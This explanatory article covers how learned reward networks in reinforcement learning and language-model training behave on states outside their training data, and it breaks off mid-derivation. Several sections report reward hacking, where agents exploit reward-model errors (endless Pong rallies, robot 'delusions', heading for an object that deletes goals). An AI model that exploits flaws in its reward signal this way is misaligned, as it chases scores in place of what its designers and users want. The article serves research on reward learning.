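# How learned reward networks behave on states outside their training data

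## Learned reward functions and the data they are trained on

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out behavior, receives a score for it, and shifts toward behavior that scores higher. The rule that produces the scores is called the reward function. Programmers can write this rule themselves for some tasks, for instance by giving a point for every goal in a video game, but nobody knows how to write it for many others. Gleave and Toyer (2022) note in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even pushing a peg into a hole from camera images needs a non-trivial reward function, and that most real tasks need a far more complex one. When nobody can write the reward function by hand, engineers train a neural network to learn it from human data, such as recorded demonstrations or judgments about which of two attempts went better.

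A reward network is a neural network trained to assign a number to a state, to a state and an action, or to a text. Because human data is expensive, the network learns from a small sample of situations and then scores a much larger set. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players with human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the network alone scored the rest. Researchers study how such networks behave in situations outside the sample because a program that searches for high scores may well end up in them.

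### States, policies and the true reward

*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) uses a small task in which an agent, the program that chooses the actions, moves across a grid toward a goal block. The state is an 11-by-11 greyscale image of the grid, and an action is a move. At the start of each episode (one run of the task), the goal appears at random in the top left or the bottom right. The agent receives 1 when it reaches and covers the goal, and 0 otherwise. This is the true reward, which the designers want the agent to maximize. Designers can write the true reward in a few lines of code for a simulation, but they usually can't for tasks outside simulations, so they use a learned reward function as a substitute.

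A policy, written $\pi$, gives the probability of each action in each state. When the agent follows a policy, it leaves behind a trajectory of states and actions $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots$, and reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and the episode ends at the goal, an agent that arrives on its fifth move has a return of $0.9^4$, about 0.66, and one that arrives on its tenth move has a return of about 0.39. The standard formal description of such a task is a Markov decision process, which consists of the states, the actions, the rules by which one state leads to the next, the discount factor and the reward.

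The expectation in this formula is over the states the policy visits. If the policy changes, those states change too, and a reward network that was accurate on the old states may have to score new ones.

### Three ways to fit a reward network

The most direct method is regression. Someone supplies a number $r_i$ for each of $N$ inputs $x_i$, and training adjusts the network $\hat r$ to make the mean squared error small:

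$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(\hat r(x_i) - r_i\right)^2$$

Michaud and colleagues did this with the true reward of the grid task, on moves recorded from an expert policy. When the labels are only "solved" or "not solved", a classification loss replaces the squared error. *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues, 2020) used such labels for individual time steps of a simulated robot arm.

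People are not very good at supplying absolute numbers. In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) had annotators draw a curve of a robot's progress over the course of a video. The annotators largely agreed on which moments of an episode were better than others, but their curves differed in overall scale. Cabi and colleagues therefore gave up on regressing the drawn values and trained the network mainly on the order of the frames. Whenever the curve put one frame more than 0.2 above another, the loss pushed the network to score that frame at least 0.1 higher. Another term pushed the outputs for successful frames above 0.9 and those for unsuccessful frames below 0.7.

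Comparisons do without absolute numbers altogether. Christiano and colleagues showed people two clips of the agent's behavior, each one to two seconds long, and had them pick the better one. Let $\hat R(\sigma)$ be the sum of the network's outputs over a clip $\sigma$. The Bradley-Terry model turns the two sums into a probability of preference,

$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\left(\hat R(\sigma^1) - \hat R(\sigma^2)\right)\right)}$$

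and the loss is the sum of $-\log \hat P$ over the choices that people actually made. (A tie counts half for each side.) Equal sums give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. No single state ever receives a label. The network has to work out from many clips which moments made the difference, and because only differences enter the loss, the zero point of the reward stays open. Christiano and colleagues also tried regression on the true total of each clip. On the simulated robots comparisons worked much better, which they put down to the widely varying scale of the rewards; on the Atari games neither method won consistently.

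With demonstrations there are no judgments at all, only a record of what an expert did. Inferring a reward from such a record is inverse reinforcement learning, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes it as ill-posed, since infinitely many reward functions could explain the same behavior. The maximum-entropy method makes the problem tractable with an assumption about the expert: in an environment without randomness, the probability of a trajectory grows exponentially with its return. Occasional mistakes by the expert then have a low probability but not a probability of zero. Training raises the likelihood of the demonstrations, and Gleave and Toyer derive the direction of each step for a reward with parameters $\theta$:

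$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \nabla_\theta \hat r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \nabla_\theta \hat r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy that maximizes the current reward plus a bonus for randomness. Each update raises the reward on states the expert visited and lowers it on states this policy visits. When the two averages match, the update is zero.

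Finding $\pi_\theta$ anew at every step is costly. A common shortcut trains a discriminator, a classifier whose output $D$ is the probability that a state and action came from the expert:

$$L_D = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\left[\log D(s,a)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\left(1 - D(s,a)\right)\right]$$

The policy then trains on a reward computed from the classifier's output $D$, for example $\log D - \log(1-D)$, and training alternates between the classifier and the policy. If the classifier could represent any function, its best output for a given input would be $p_E/(p_E + p_\pi)$, where $p_E$ and $p_\pi$ are the densities of expert and policy data at that input.

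The method also works on recorded data alone. One variant that Konyushkova and colleagues tested labels every moment of a demonstration 1 and every moment of the other recordings 0. Some of these labels are wrong, because the early part of a demonstration shows no success yet and some of the other recordings contain successes. The variant therefore needs extra regularization.

### Fitting the reward once, or again and again

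In the two-step offline procedure, engineers fit the reward network to a fixed dataset, freeze it, and then optimize a policy against it. This is appealing in fields such as healthcare, where trial and error on the real system is expensive or unethical. Konyushkova and colleagues had about 8,000 recorded episodes for each of four manipulation tasks. They made half of the episodes available for fitting the reward network, used the network to label each recorded time step with a reward, and trained a policy from the recordings without running the robot. *SR-Reward* (2025) addresses a setting with even less information, where there is only a limited set of expert demonstrations and no knowledge of the true reward or of how actions change the state.

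"Offline" can describe the reward, the policy, or both, and the distinction affects how much the reward network must extrapolate. A policy trained only on recordings receives rewards only for recorded states, while one trained in a live environment with a frozen reward is scored on any state it can reach. Konyushkova and colleagues found that policy training tolerated imperfect reward models fairly well. But their networks only had to label recordings from the same pool that had supplied the training data, so the finding provides little evidence about a frozen reward in a live environment.

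Christiano and colleagues trained the reward network and the policy at the same time. The policy learned from the current predicted reward while people compared clips of its recent behavior, and the network trained on all comparisons so far. New labels therefore covered states the policy had recently visited. When the researchers instead collected all comparisons at the beginning of training, performance was poor. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. The researchers explain this by a shift in the states the policy visits during training, which leaves a network trained only on early behavior capturing only part of the true reward.

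Cabi and colleagues met a similar problem on a real robot. In early rounds their reward networks gave high values to undesired behavior, errors they called "delusions", and the policies often exploited them. An annotator then labelled some of the episodes where this happened, and the team retrained the reward network and trained a new policy. Two or three such cycles per task were typically enough. Maximum-entropy learning with a live policy makes this kind of correction without further human labels. Each update lowers the reward in states the current policy visits more often than the expert does, so this correction, like the one based on annotation, stops when the reward is frozen.

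### What the training data cover

The support of the training data is the region of inputs that the data cover. It includes every input that enters the loss: the labelled frames, both clips of every comparison, the demonstrations, and the non-expert data that a discriminator learns to distinguish from them. For images or joint angles, this region has no sharp boundary. Inputs rarely recur exactly, so an input counts as covered if it is close enough to training examples for them to constrain the network's output. Inputs outside the region are off-support, and the values the network gives them are its extrapolation. The term "extrapolation" is used for three different situations.

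Some states never appear in the training data even though the agent could reach them. If the expert in a grid world always walks straight to the goal, no training image shows the agent in a far-off corner, so the loss has no term for that state. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, notes that minimizing average training error, the usual practice, gives no guarantee for inputs outside the training distribution. In inverse reinforcement learning from fixed data, the learned reward can then misdescribe the task and misguide the agent, a failure that *CLARE* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) calls reward extrapolation error. *CLARE* attributes it to demonstrations that cover only some of the states, combined with a network flexible enough to fit them in many ways. *BiCQL-ML* (2025) motivates its own method by saying that existing ones often overestimate the reward of unseen actions.

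Thin coverage is a milder problem. Suppose that five of 10,000 labelled states lie in some region and the network is wrong by 0.5 on each. These errors add only 0.000125 to the mean squared error, so training may never correct them. Human labelling can easily leave regions thinly covered. Christiano and colleagues suspected that their contractors' uneven pace had concentrated the labels in narrow parts of the state space, and Cabi and colleagues had annotators label episodes from older tasks to widen the coverage. Adding labels in the thinly covered regions is a remedy.

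A learned reward network can fail when the environment itself changes, as the grid task shows. The network of Michaud and colleagues took two images, one from before a move and one from after it. Its output closely matched the true reward on moves from the original grid, but it had learned a different rule. The true reward depends on whether the agent now covers a block that was a goal in the earlier image. The network's output was about 1 whenever the later image showed no goal block, which includes cases where the agent stands on the goal and hides it. Because every episode had exactly one goal, the two rules agreed on every move up to and including the agent's arrival, and more data of this kind could not have distinguished them. When Michaud and colleagues edited the images to remove the goal, the output was close to 1, although the true reward was 0. When they added a second goal, with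 the agent standing on one of the two, the output was close to 0, although the true reward was 1.

These errors did surprisingly little harm because they did not change which behavior earned the most learned reward. In a grid with two goals, the network's output was slightly negative away from the goals and about zero on them, so reaching a goal was still the better choice. A policy trained on this learned reward earned almost the same true return as one trained on the true reward. Michaud and colleagues also describe an environment where the same network would fail completely, because it contains an object that deletes all goal blocks on contact. Touching the object would earn more learned reward than reaching a goal, so the agent would head for the object and earn a true return of zero.

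### Prompts and responses as states

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe this as a Markov decision process with the reward missing. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the old text with that token appended. In practice, the reward network usually scores a prompt $x$ together with a whole response $y$. Annotators choose between two responses to the same prompt, and the loss for each choice is again the Bradley-Terry loss, $-\log \sigma\left(\hat r(x, y^+) - \hat r(x, y^-)\right)$, where $\sigma$ is now the logistic function, $y^+$ is the preferred response and $y^-$ is the other. Developers then freeze the reward network and train the language model to score highly on it, commonly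 with a penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point.

A language model can in principle produce any string of tokens, whereas a robot can reach only physically possible states. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ strings of 100 tokens, so even a very large set of comparisons covers only a tiny fraction of them. Whether most of the remaining strings matter depends on how far training moves the language model from the kind of text that the annotators compared.

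Keeping the policy to states covered by the training data would avoid the problem, but Sun and van der Schaar note that a policy learned offline under this restriction may not improve beyond what the data show. Improvement beyond the demonstrations is a large part of what people want from a learned reward. A reward network's usefulness therefore depends on the rewards it assigns to states outside its data and on how an optimizer uses them. The policy will avoid states whose reward is too low, and so may miss good ones, and it has an incentive to visit states whose reward is too high. *Learning Value Functions from Undirected State-only Experience* (2022) describes the latter danger in a closely related case, where a learned estimate of future return serves as the reward and the optimal policy may seek out states with spuriously high values.

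## What the training data leave undetermined

The loss has no term for states outside the training data, so two reward functions can fit the data equally well and still assign completely different rewards to such a state. Even a task with five states can show this.

### Two reward tables with the same loss

The states A, B, C, D and E lie in a row. At each step the agent stays where it is or moves to a neighboring state, and it receives the reward of the state it ends up in. The true reward is 0 in A, 1 in B, 2 in C, and -5 in both D and E. People have compared A, B and C with one another thousands of times, each pair equally often, but nobody has compared D or E with anything.

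If people's answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, they prefer B to A with probability

$$\hat P(B \succ A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(1-0)}} \approx 0.73$$

They prefer C to B equally often, because the difference is again 1, and they prefer C to A about 88% of the time. A reward table with the values 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C reproduces these rates exactly. Its average loss is about 0.51 per comparison, and no other table can do better. But the loss is the same whatever the table contains for D and E. Here are two such tables, with the policy that maximizes each one when the agent starts at C and the discount factor is 0.9:

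| Reward table | A | B | C | D | E | Average loss | Best policy from C | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0 | 1 | 2 | -5 | -5 | 0.51 | Stay at C | 20 |
| Inflated | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0.51 | Move to D and never come back | -50 |

(A constant reward of $v$ per step adds up to $v/(1-0.9) = 10v$.) The two policies also differ if the agent starts at D, where it leaves for C at once with the accurate table but stays in D or E with the inflated one. An error smaller than 10 can have the same effect. If D and E have the same value, any value above 2 is enough to make the agent leave C.

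### Where the gradient is zero

The gradient of the loss explains why training never corrects the inflated table. Take one comparison in which people preferred clip $\sigma^+$ to clip $\sigma^-$, with loss $\ell = -\log \hat P(\sigma^+ \succ \sigma^-)$. If the reward function is a table with a separate entry for each state, the derivative of the loss with respect to the entry for state $s$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \hat r(s)} = -\left(1 - \hat P(\sigma^+ \succ \sigma^-)\right)\left(n^+(s) - n^-(s)\right)$$

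where $n^+(s)$ and $n^-(s)$ count how often $s$ occurs in the two clips. For a state that occurs in neither clip, both counts are zero and so is the derivative. D and E therefore keep whatever values they had before training. Even a state that people did see gets no update from a comparison if it occurs equally often in both clips.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a more general version of this for rewards that are a weighted sum of $d$ known features. Let $x_i$ be the difference between the feature vectors of the two options in comparison $i$. The gradient is a weighted sum of these differences, so the loss is completely flat in any direction at right angles to all of them. For $n$ comparisons, true weights $\theta^*$ and fitted weights $\hat\theta$, they show that with probability at least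 $1-\delta$

$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|_{\Sigma} \le C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i x_i^\top$$

where $C$ is a constant. The norm on the left measures error only in directions that the comparisons cover, and an error in any other direction counts as zero, however large it is. Four times as many comparisons of A, B and C halve the bound, but the bound never applied to D and E. For nonlinear reward functions, which include neural networks, the bound of Zhu and colleagues also contains a term that does not shrink as $n$ grows, and they leave open whether a better analysis could remove it.

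Maximum-entropy learning can correct high rewards at states the expert never visits if it samples from the current policy during training, because its updates also lower the reward wherever the policy goes more often than the expert. Suppose the expert starts at A, walks to C and stays there, but the learned reward table starts with a high value of 5 for D and E. The policy then visits D and E, and the updates lower both values until it stops going there. This correction requires running the policy, either in the real environment or in a model of it.

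With demonstrations alone, there are no policy samples, so the loss contains only the term that raises the reward on expert data. Nothing lowers D or E, and the network can keep reducing the loss by raising the reward of every state without limit. Offline methods therefore need a substitute for the missing samples. A discriminator uses recordings of non-expert behavior, while Yue and colleagues, who named the reward extrapolation error, run the policy in a model of the environment that they learn from the recordings. In both cases, the reward falls only in places that the substitute samples reach.

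### Ambiguity that remains with unlimited data

Asking people to compare C and D would quickly show which table is accurate in the five-state example. They would choose C 99.9% of the time, whereas the inflated table predicts 5%. A single answer in favor of C is thus about 21 times as likely under the accurate table as under the inflated one.

Other ambiguities remain no matter how much data anyone collects. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, catalogue them for the common types of human data. They assume that the learner sees everything a data source could produce, for example every possible comparison repeated indefinitely, and ask which reward functions still fit the data.

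The simplest case is an additive constant, which does not affect comparisons between clips of equal length. In a task that never ends, it also leaves the optimal policy unchanged. If the agent can end an episode early, a constant can matter, because the agent collects it more times in a longer episode. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their learned rewards to have zero mean and a constant standard deviation. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that in language models the constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because annotators only compare responses to the same prompt.

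Adding a constant to the rewards is harmless only if it is added to every state's reward, and comparisons of A, B and C cannot ensure that. The values -3, -2 and -1 fit these comparisons as well as 0, 1 and 2 do. If D and E both have a value of 0, the agent leaves C under the first set of values and stays there under the second. For the same reason, a "neutral" reward for an unseen state is not well defined until something fixes the zero point.

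Some comparison data also leave the scale of the rewards undetermined. If people always picked the better option, their choices would reveal the order of the rewards but not their size, so multiplying all rewards by 10 would not change the choices. With Bradley-Terry noise, the error rate reveals the size, because people make fewer mistakes when the difference in reward is larger. Noisy comparisons therefore contain more information than noiseless ones. Skalse and colleagues caution that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having unlimited data.

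Potential shaping is harder to spot because it changes the rewards unevenly. It assigns each state a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, and changes the reward for a move from $s$ to $s'$ as follows:

$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Let $\Phi$ be 10 at C and 0 everywhere else, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Entering C adds 9 to the reward, each step spent at C subtracts 1, and leaving C subtracts 10. An agent that starts at C and stays forever loses $1/(1-0.9) = 10$ in total, and one that leaves immediately and never returns also loses 10. The terms cancel along any path, so every policy from C loses the same amount and the best policy stays the same. Adding a constant to the reward in an endless task is the special case in which all states have the same potential.

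Demonstrations by an optimal expert leave more of the reward undetermined, because the expert may never enter some reachable states. Skalse and colleagues show that the reward in those states can vary greatly, though not arbitrarily. If the expert stays at C, going to D cannot be the better choice, but a learner can infer this only if it knows where that step leads and assumes that the expert is optimal. A high reward inside D still fits the data if the step into D carries a large enough penalty.

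Most of these ambiguities are harmless while the environment stays the same. Skalse and colleagues find that Bradley-Terry comparisons, and demonstrations from any of the three standard models of an expert, determine the reward well enough to compute an optimal policy. Noiseless comparisons are an exception because they give only the order of preference, and in an environment with randomness the agent has to weigh the size of a gain against its probability.

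In a new environment whose reachable states are very different from the old ones, the learned reward depends mostly on the learning method's inductive bias, meaning which of the functions that fit the data the method tends to select. Small changes to the environment can also leave the reward undetermined. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, and the true reward is 1 either way. Only the average can be inferred from demonstrations, so rewards of 11 and -9 fit equally well. If the first outcome has a probability of 90% in the new environment, the true average is still 1 but the learned average is 9. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the reward can depend on the next state, as it does here, the learned average can take any value wherever the transition probabilities differ.

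### What held-out accuracy can measure

Engineers usually check a reward network on examples withheld from training. Christiano and colleagues set aside a fraction $1/e$ (about 37%) of the comparisons for each of their reward networks. They adjusted the strength of regularization to keep the loss on these comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. This check detects overfitting, in which a network memorizes individual answers and does badly on new ones from the same source.

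Testing on held-out comparisons of A, B and C cannot reveal the error in the inflated table. Both tables predict people's choices in these comparisons correctly about 78% of the time, which is the best any predictor can do with answers this noisy. A million more held-out comparisons would make that estimate more precise but would still not include D or E.

Eisenstein and colleagues observed the same thing with real networks. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward networks on the same data, starting from five language models that differed only in the random seed of their pretraining. The 25 networks had almost the same accuracy on held-out data. At the largest of the three sizes, 3 billion parameters, accuracy on a summarization task averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. The researchers then used each network to pick the best of 16 responses. Two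 networks with different pretraining seeds picked different responses more than half the time.

Networks with a different pretraining seed also gave the chosen response a significantly lower reward than the network used to choose it did, so near-ties may explain some of these differences but probably not all. This gap did not disappear in larger models. When the researchers trained a language model on one of the rewards, the networks agreed less about its new outputs, especially if only a weak penalty kept the language model near its starting point. Disagreement proves that at least one network is wrong, but networks with the same data and a similar design can make the same mistake, so agreement would not prove that any of them is right.

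A reward network's accuracy is always measured on a particular set of pairs. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes that standard benchmarks use pairs from a fixed collection, whereas during training the reward network scores only what the current policy produces. If the policy's outputs differ substantially from the benchmark pairs, the benchmark accuracy may be misleading. A better test would use human judgments of the trained policy's behavior, but people can make those judgments only after a policy has been trained on the reward.

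The size of the predicted reward also doesn't show when a model is wrong. The position paper *Position* (2026), which argues that reward models for robots need data on bad behavior, compares three such models' rankings of robot attempts with people's. On tool use, the most subtle task, the models predicted high rewards even though they put only 52% to 62% of pairs in the same order as people did, where guessing would give 50%.

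### How shared weights set the values of unseen states

In a table, D keeps its starting value. A neural network computes the reward of every state with the same weights, so an update for B and C also changes D. Suppose the network has a single weight $w$ and computes $\hat r = w \cdot p$, where the position $p$ is 0 for A and 4 for E. One comparison in which people prefer C to B raises $w$ by some amount $u$. This raises the reward of C by $2u$, that of D by $3u$ and that of E by $4u$, so the states that nobody compared move the most. After many comparisons $w$ settles at 1, which fits A, B and C perfectly and gives D a reward of 3 and E a reward of 4. These numbers come from the data, and they are wrong by 8 and 9. (Larger networks do not in general continue a trend this simply.)

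Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, derive the corresponding formula for language models. Their explicit reward model computes the reward from a hidden representation $h$, a list of numbers into which the language model converts a prompt and response. If only the final layer changes during training, one step on a comparison between a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$ to prompt $x$ changes the reward of an unseen pair $(\bar x, \bar y)$ by

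$$\Delta \hat r(\bar x, \bar y) = \eta\, g \,\left\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-}\right\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong answer. The reward of the unseen response rises if its representation is more closely aligned with that of the preferred response than with that of the rejected one. Whether it should rise is a question about human preferences, and the formula contains no information about what people think of $\bar y$.

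Sharing can give the right answer, as in an example from Zhu and colleagues. The agent chooses once among four actions whose rewards are sums of feature weights. Action 1 has features X and Y, action 2 has only X, action 3 has neither, and action 4 has only Y. The true weights are -1 for X and 0.1 for Y, so action 4 is the best. The data consist of $n-1$ comparisons of actions 1 and 2 and one comparison of actions 2 and 3. No comparison includes action 4, but actions 1 and 2 differ only in Y, so many comparisons of them give a good estimate of Y's weight, which is also action 4's reward.

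The weight of X, however, depends on one answer. That answer favors action 2 about 27% of the time. When it does, the fitted weight of X is positive, and the policy chooses action 1 or 2 and loses at least 1 in true reward. Further comparisons of actions 1 and 2 do not help, because the expected loss of reward is at least 0.1 for every $n$ above 1.

How a network computes its reward can determine whether it ranks unseen inputs correctly or backwards. Razin and colleagues compared explicit reward models with implicit ones, in which the reward measures how much training has raised the probability of a response relative to a reference model. Both versions started from the same language models and used the same data and loss. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the researchers wrote four responses that agreed, which they marked as preferred, and four that disagreed.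 Both versions ranked these responses perfectly, even for new prompts. When the responses were paraphrased, the explicit models were still 100% accurate, while the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. After training on general chat data, however, the implicit models did about as well as the explicit ones or better on mathematics and code.

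## How neural networks extend a reward beyond the data

A network with a single weight can only continue the trend in its data. Larger networks could continue it in almost any way, but in practice they show regular patterns. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proves that the output of a common kind of network approaches a straight line as the input moves away from the origin. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) finds that predictions often drift toward a constant as inputs become more unusual.

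The two patterns can give very different rewards for the same state. Suppose that the state is a position $x$ between 0 and 10 and that the true reward is

$$r(x) = 3 - |x - 3|$$

This reward rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to a peak of 3 at $x = 3$, then falls to -4 at $x = 10$. The training data evenly cover positions from 0 to 2, where the true reward equals $x$, so the data contain no evidence of the peak. A network that continues the line predicts a reward of 10 at $x = 10$, while one that returns to the average training reward predicts 1. Both overestimate the true reward, the first by 14 and the second by 5.

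### Why ReLU networks continue in straight lines

A feedforward network computes weighted sums of its inputs, passes each sum through a simple function called the activation, and repeats this layer by layer. A common activation is the ReLU, $\max(0, z)$, which is flat for negative sums and linear for positive ones. A ReLU network therefore divides the input space into a finite number of regions and is linear within each. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that every ray from the origin eventually enters a region that it never leaves, so from there on the output changes linearly with distance along the ray.

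This holds for any depth, any width and any training loss, because it depends only on the architecture. It gives neither the slope of the line nor the distance at which the line begins. Xu and colleagues address the distance. For a direction $v$ and a distance $t$ from the origin, they prove that the slope of the trained network $f$ approaches a constant $\beta_v$:

$$\left|\frac{f\big((t+h)v\big) - f(tv)}{h} - \beta_v\right| = O\!\left(\frac{1}{t}\right) \quad \text{for any } h > 0$$

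Doubling the distance halves the bound on the deviation. The theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks trained with a squared-error loss in the "neural tangent kernel regime", an idealization in which the network is infinitely wide, starts from suitably scaled random weights and learns in infinitely small steps. To test whether real networks behave the same way, Xu and colleagues varied depth, width, learning rate and batch size, and fitted straight lines to the predictions outside the training data. The lines always explained more than 99% of the variance, so the predictions became linear almost immediately outside the training range.

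The slope $\beta_v$ depends on the training data and the direction. Hanin (2021), in *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D*, derives it for networks with one-dimensional inputs, one hidden layer and an added linear term. Among all such networks that fit the data exactly, those with the smallest weights continue the line through the last two training points. In the running example, this line has a slope of 1 and reaches 10 at $x = 10$. Hanin leaves open whether gradient descent finds these smallest-weight networks, but experiments by Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, suggest that real training comes close to this behavior. Their ReLU networks, fitted to a sine curve, a line and a parabola, typically continued whatever trend the data showed near the edge.

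Extrapolating in a straight line is sometimes correct. Xu and colleagues prove that their idealized networks recover a linear function everywhere if there are enough training data and the data extend in all directions from the origin. *Exactness at Inference* by Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) discusses $|x|$, which consists of two straight pieces. A ReLU network extrapolates it with almost no error if the training data include the corner where the pieces meet.

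The true reward in the running example also has a single corner, at $x = 3$. If the data covered the positions from 0 to 4, they would include the reward's fall from 3 to 2 after the corner, and extending that last piece would give exactly -4 at $x = 10$. Doubling the data range would thus remove an error of 14.

### Other activations and normalization

The activation function determines how a network's output behaves far from the training data. Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020) prove in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* that the output of a network with tanh activations approaches a constant along every ray from the origin, and that this constant can differ between directions. This happens because tanh levels off on both sides, so the output of each hidden unit eventually stops changing.

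This constant can be far from any value in the data. Rocha and colleagues fitted $x^2$ from -3 to 3 with networks of 64 hidden units. The network with a sigmoid activation, another S-shaped function, leveled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although the largest value in the training range was 9.

Many language models use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. A single GELU unit grows on one side and approaches zero on the other, so one might expect a GELU network to grow on one side only. Rocha and colleagues found that 14 of their 15 GELU networks grew without limit on both sides. The units' input weights explain this. A unit with a positive weight grows to the right and one with a negative weight grows to the left, and networks fitted to a symmetric curve usually contain both kinds. Two units with weights of 1 and -1 add up to

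$$\mathrm{GELU}(x) + \mathrm{GELU}(-x) = x\,\mathrm{erf}\!\left(x/\sqrt{2}\right)$$

which is close to $|x|$ for large $x$ in either direction (erf is the error function, which approaches 1 on the right and -1 on the left). In the one exception, the weights all ended up positive, so the left side returned to a constant.

Ziyin and colleagues give a theoretical argument that activations resembling ReLU far from zero, such as Swish and Leaky ReLU, also lead to straight-line extrapolation. These lines could be flat, but one GELU network had measured slopes of 5.50 on the right and -5.93 on the left.

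Some researchers have tried to make networks extrapolate correctly by choosing a suitable activation function. Xu and colleagues found that tanh networks extrapolate tanh curves well if the training range is wide enough, but extrapolate other curves badly. Ziyin and colleagues proposed the activation $x + \sin^2(x)$ for periodic data and reported good results on small problems. In *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks*, Belcak and Wattenhofer (2022) later found that this activation consistently failed to continue periodic signals. The approach is also hard to apply to rewards, because designers rarely know what shape the true reward takes outside the data.

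Layer normalization rescales the values inside a layer for each input, so they no longer grow with the size of the input. Ziomek and colleagues prove that one such layer anywhere in an infinitely wide, fully connected network keeps the output, averaged over random starting weights, bounded at every input. Without normalization, some training sets make this average grow without limit. In their experiments, the outputs of networks with a normalization layer soon leveled off outside the data. However, the bound grows with the number of training points and can lie far above every reward in the data.

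### When predictions return to the best constant guess

Suppose that someone has to predict a label without seeing the input. The best they can do is to give the same answer every time, namely the one with the lowest average loss on the training labels $y_i$:

$$c^* = \arg\min_c \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(c, y_i)$$

Kang and colleagues call $c^*$ the optimal constant solution. For squared error it is the mean of the labels, and for classification it is the share of each class in the training set.

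They tested whether predictions move toward this constant using convolutional networks on seven image datasets and DistilBERT, a small transformer, on a dataset of Amazon product reviews. The losses were cross-entropy, squared error and a Gaussian likelihood, where the network predicts both a mean and a standard deviation. The unusual inputs included noisy and blurred images, sketches in place of photographs, and skin images of patients from a different country. To measure how unusual a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The more easily the classifier did this, the closer the network's predictions were to the constant.

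With cross-entropy alone, the movement toward a constant prediction could just mean that the network's outputs shrink toward zero. The networks trained with the Gaussian loss rule that out, because they predicted a larger standard deviation on unusual inputs, as the constant solution requires. The evidence from text is weaker than the evidence from images. To make the shift larger, Kang and colleagues kept only the unusual reviews that the model had misclassified. A model's predictions are often less confident on examples it gets wrong, so this selection may itself have brought the predictions closer to the constant.

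According to one explanation, the weight matrices of a trained network respond mainly to the few directions in which the training inputs vary. Unusual inputs line up less well with these directions, so their signal weakens from layer to layer. When little signal is left, the output consists mostly of the biases, the fixed numbers that each layer adds regardless of the input. In the networks studied, the biases alone produced an output close to the optimal constant, the single prediction that minimizes average loss on the training data. The signal weakened similarly in networks with and without normalization layers.

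Kang and colleagues also report two exceptions. When they altered images of digits to fool a classifier, the signal inside the network became stronger, and the predictions moved away from the constant. The other exception was a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. Blur brought its predictions closer to the constant, but isolated noisy pixels made it predict higher ages. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. A reward network could fail in the same way if an unfamiliar state contains a strong version of a feature that the network associates with success.

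### How the same network can show both patterns

The two findings concern different kinds of inputs outside the training data. Xu and colleagues move the input farther and farther along a ray, whereas Kang and colleagues test images whose content changes while their pixel values stay within the usual range.

A ReLU network with a single bias $b$ in its last layer can do both. Its output is $f(x) = g(x) + b$, where $g$ has no biases. Multiplying the input of $g$ by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so

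$$f(tx) = t\,g(x) + b \quad \text{for } t > 0$$

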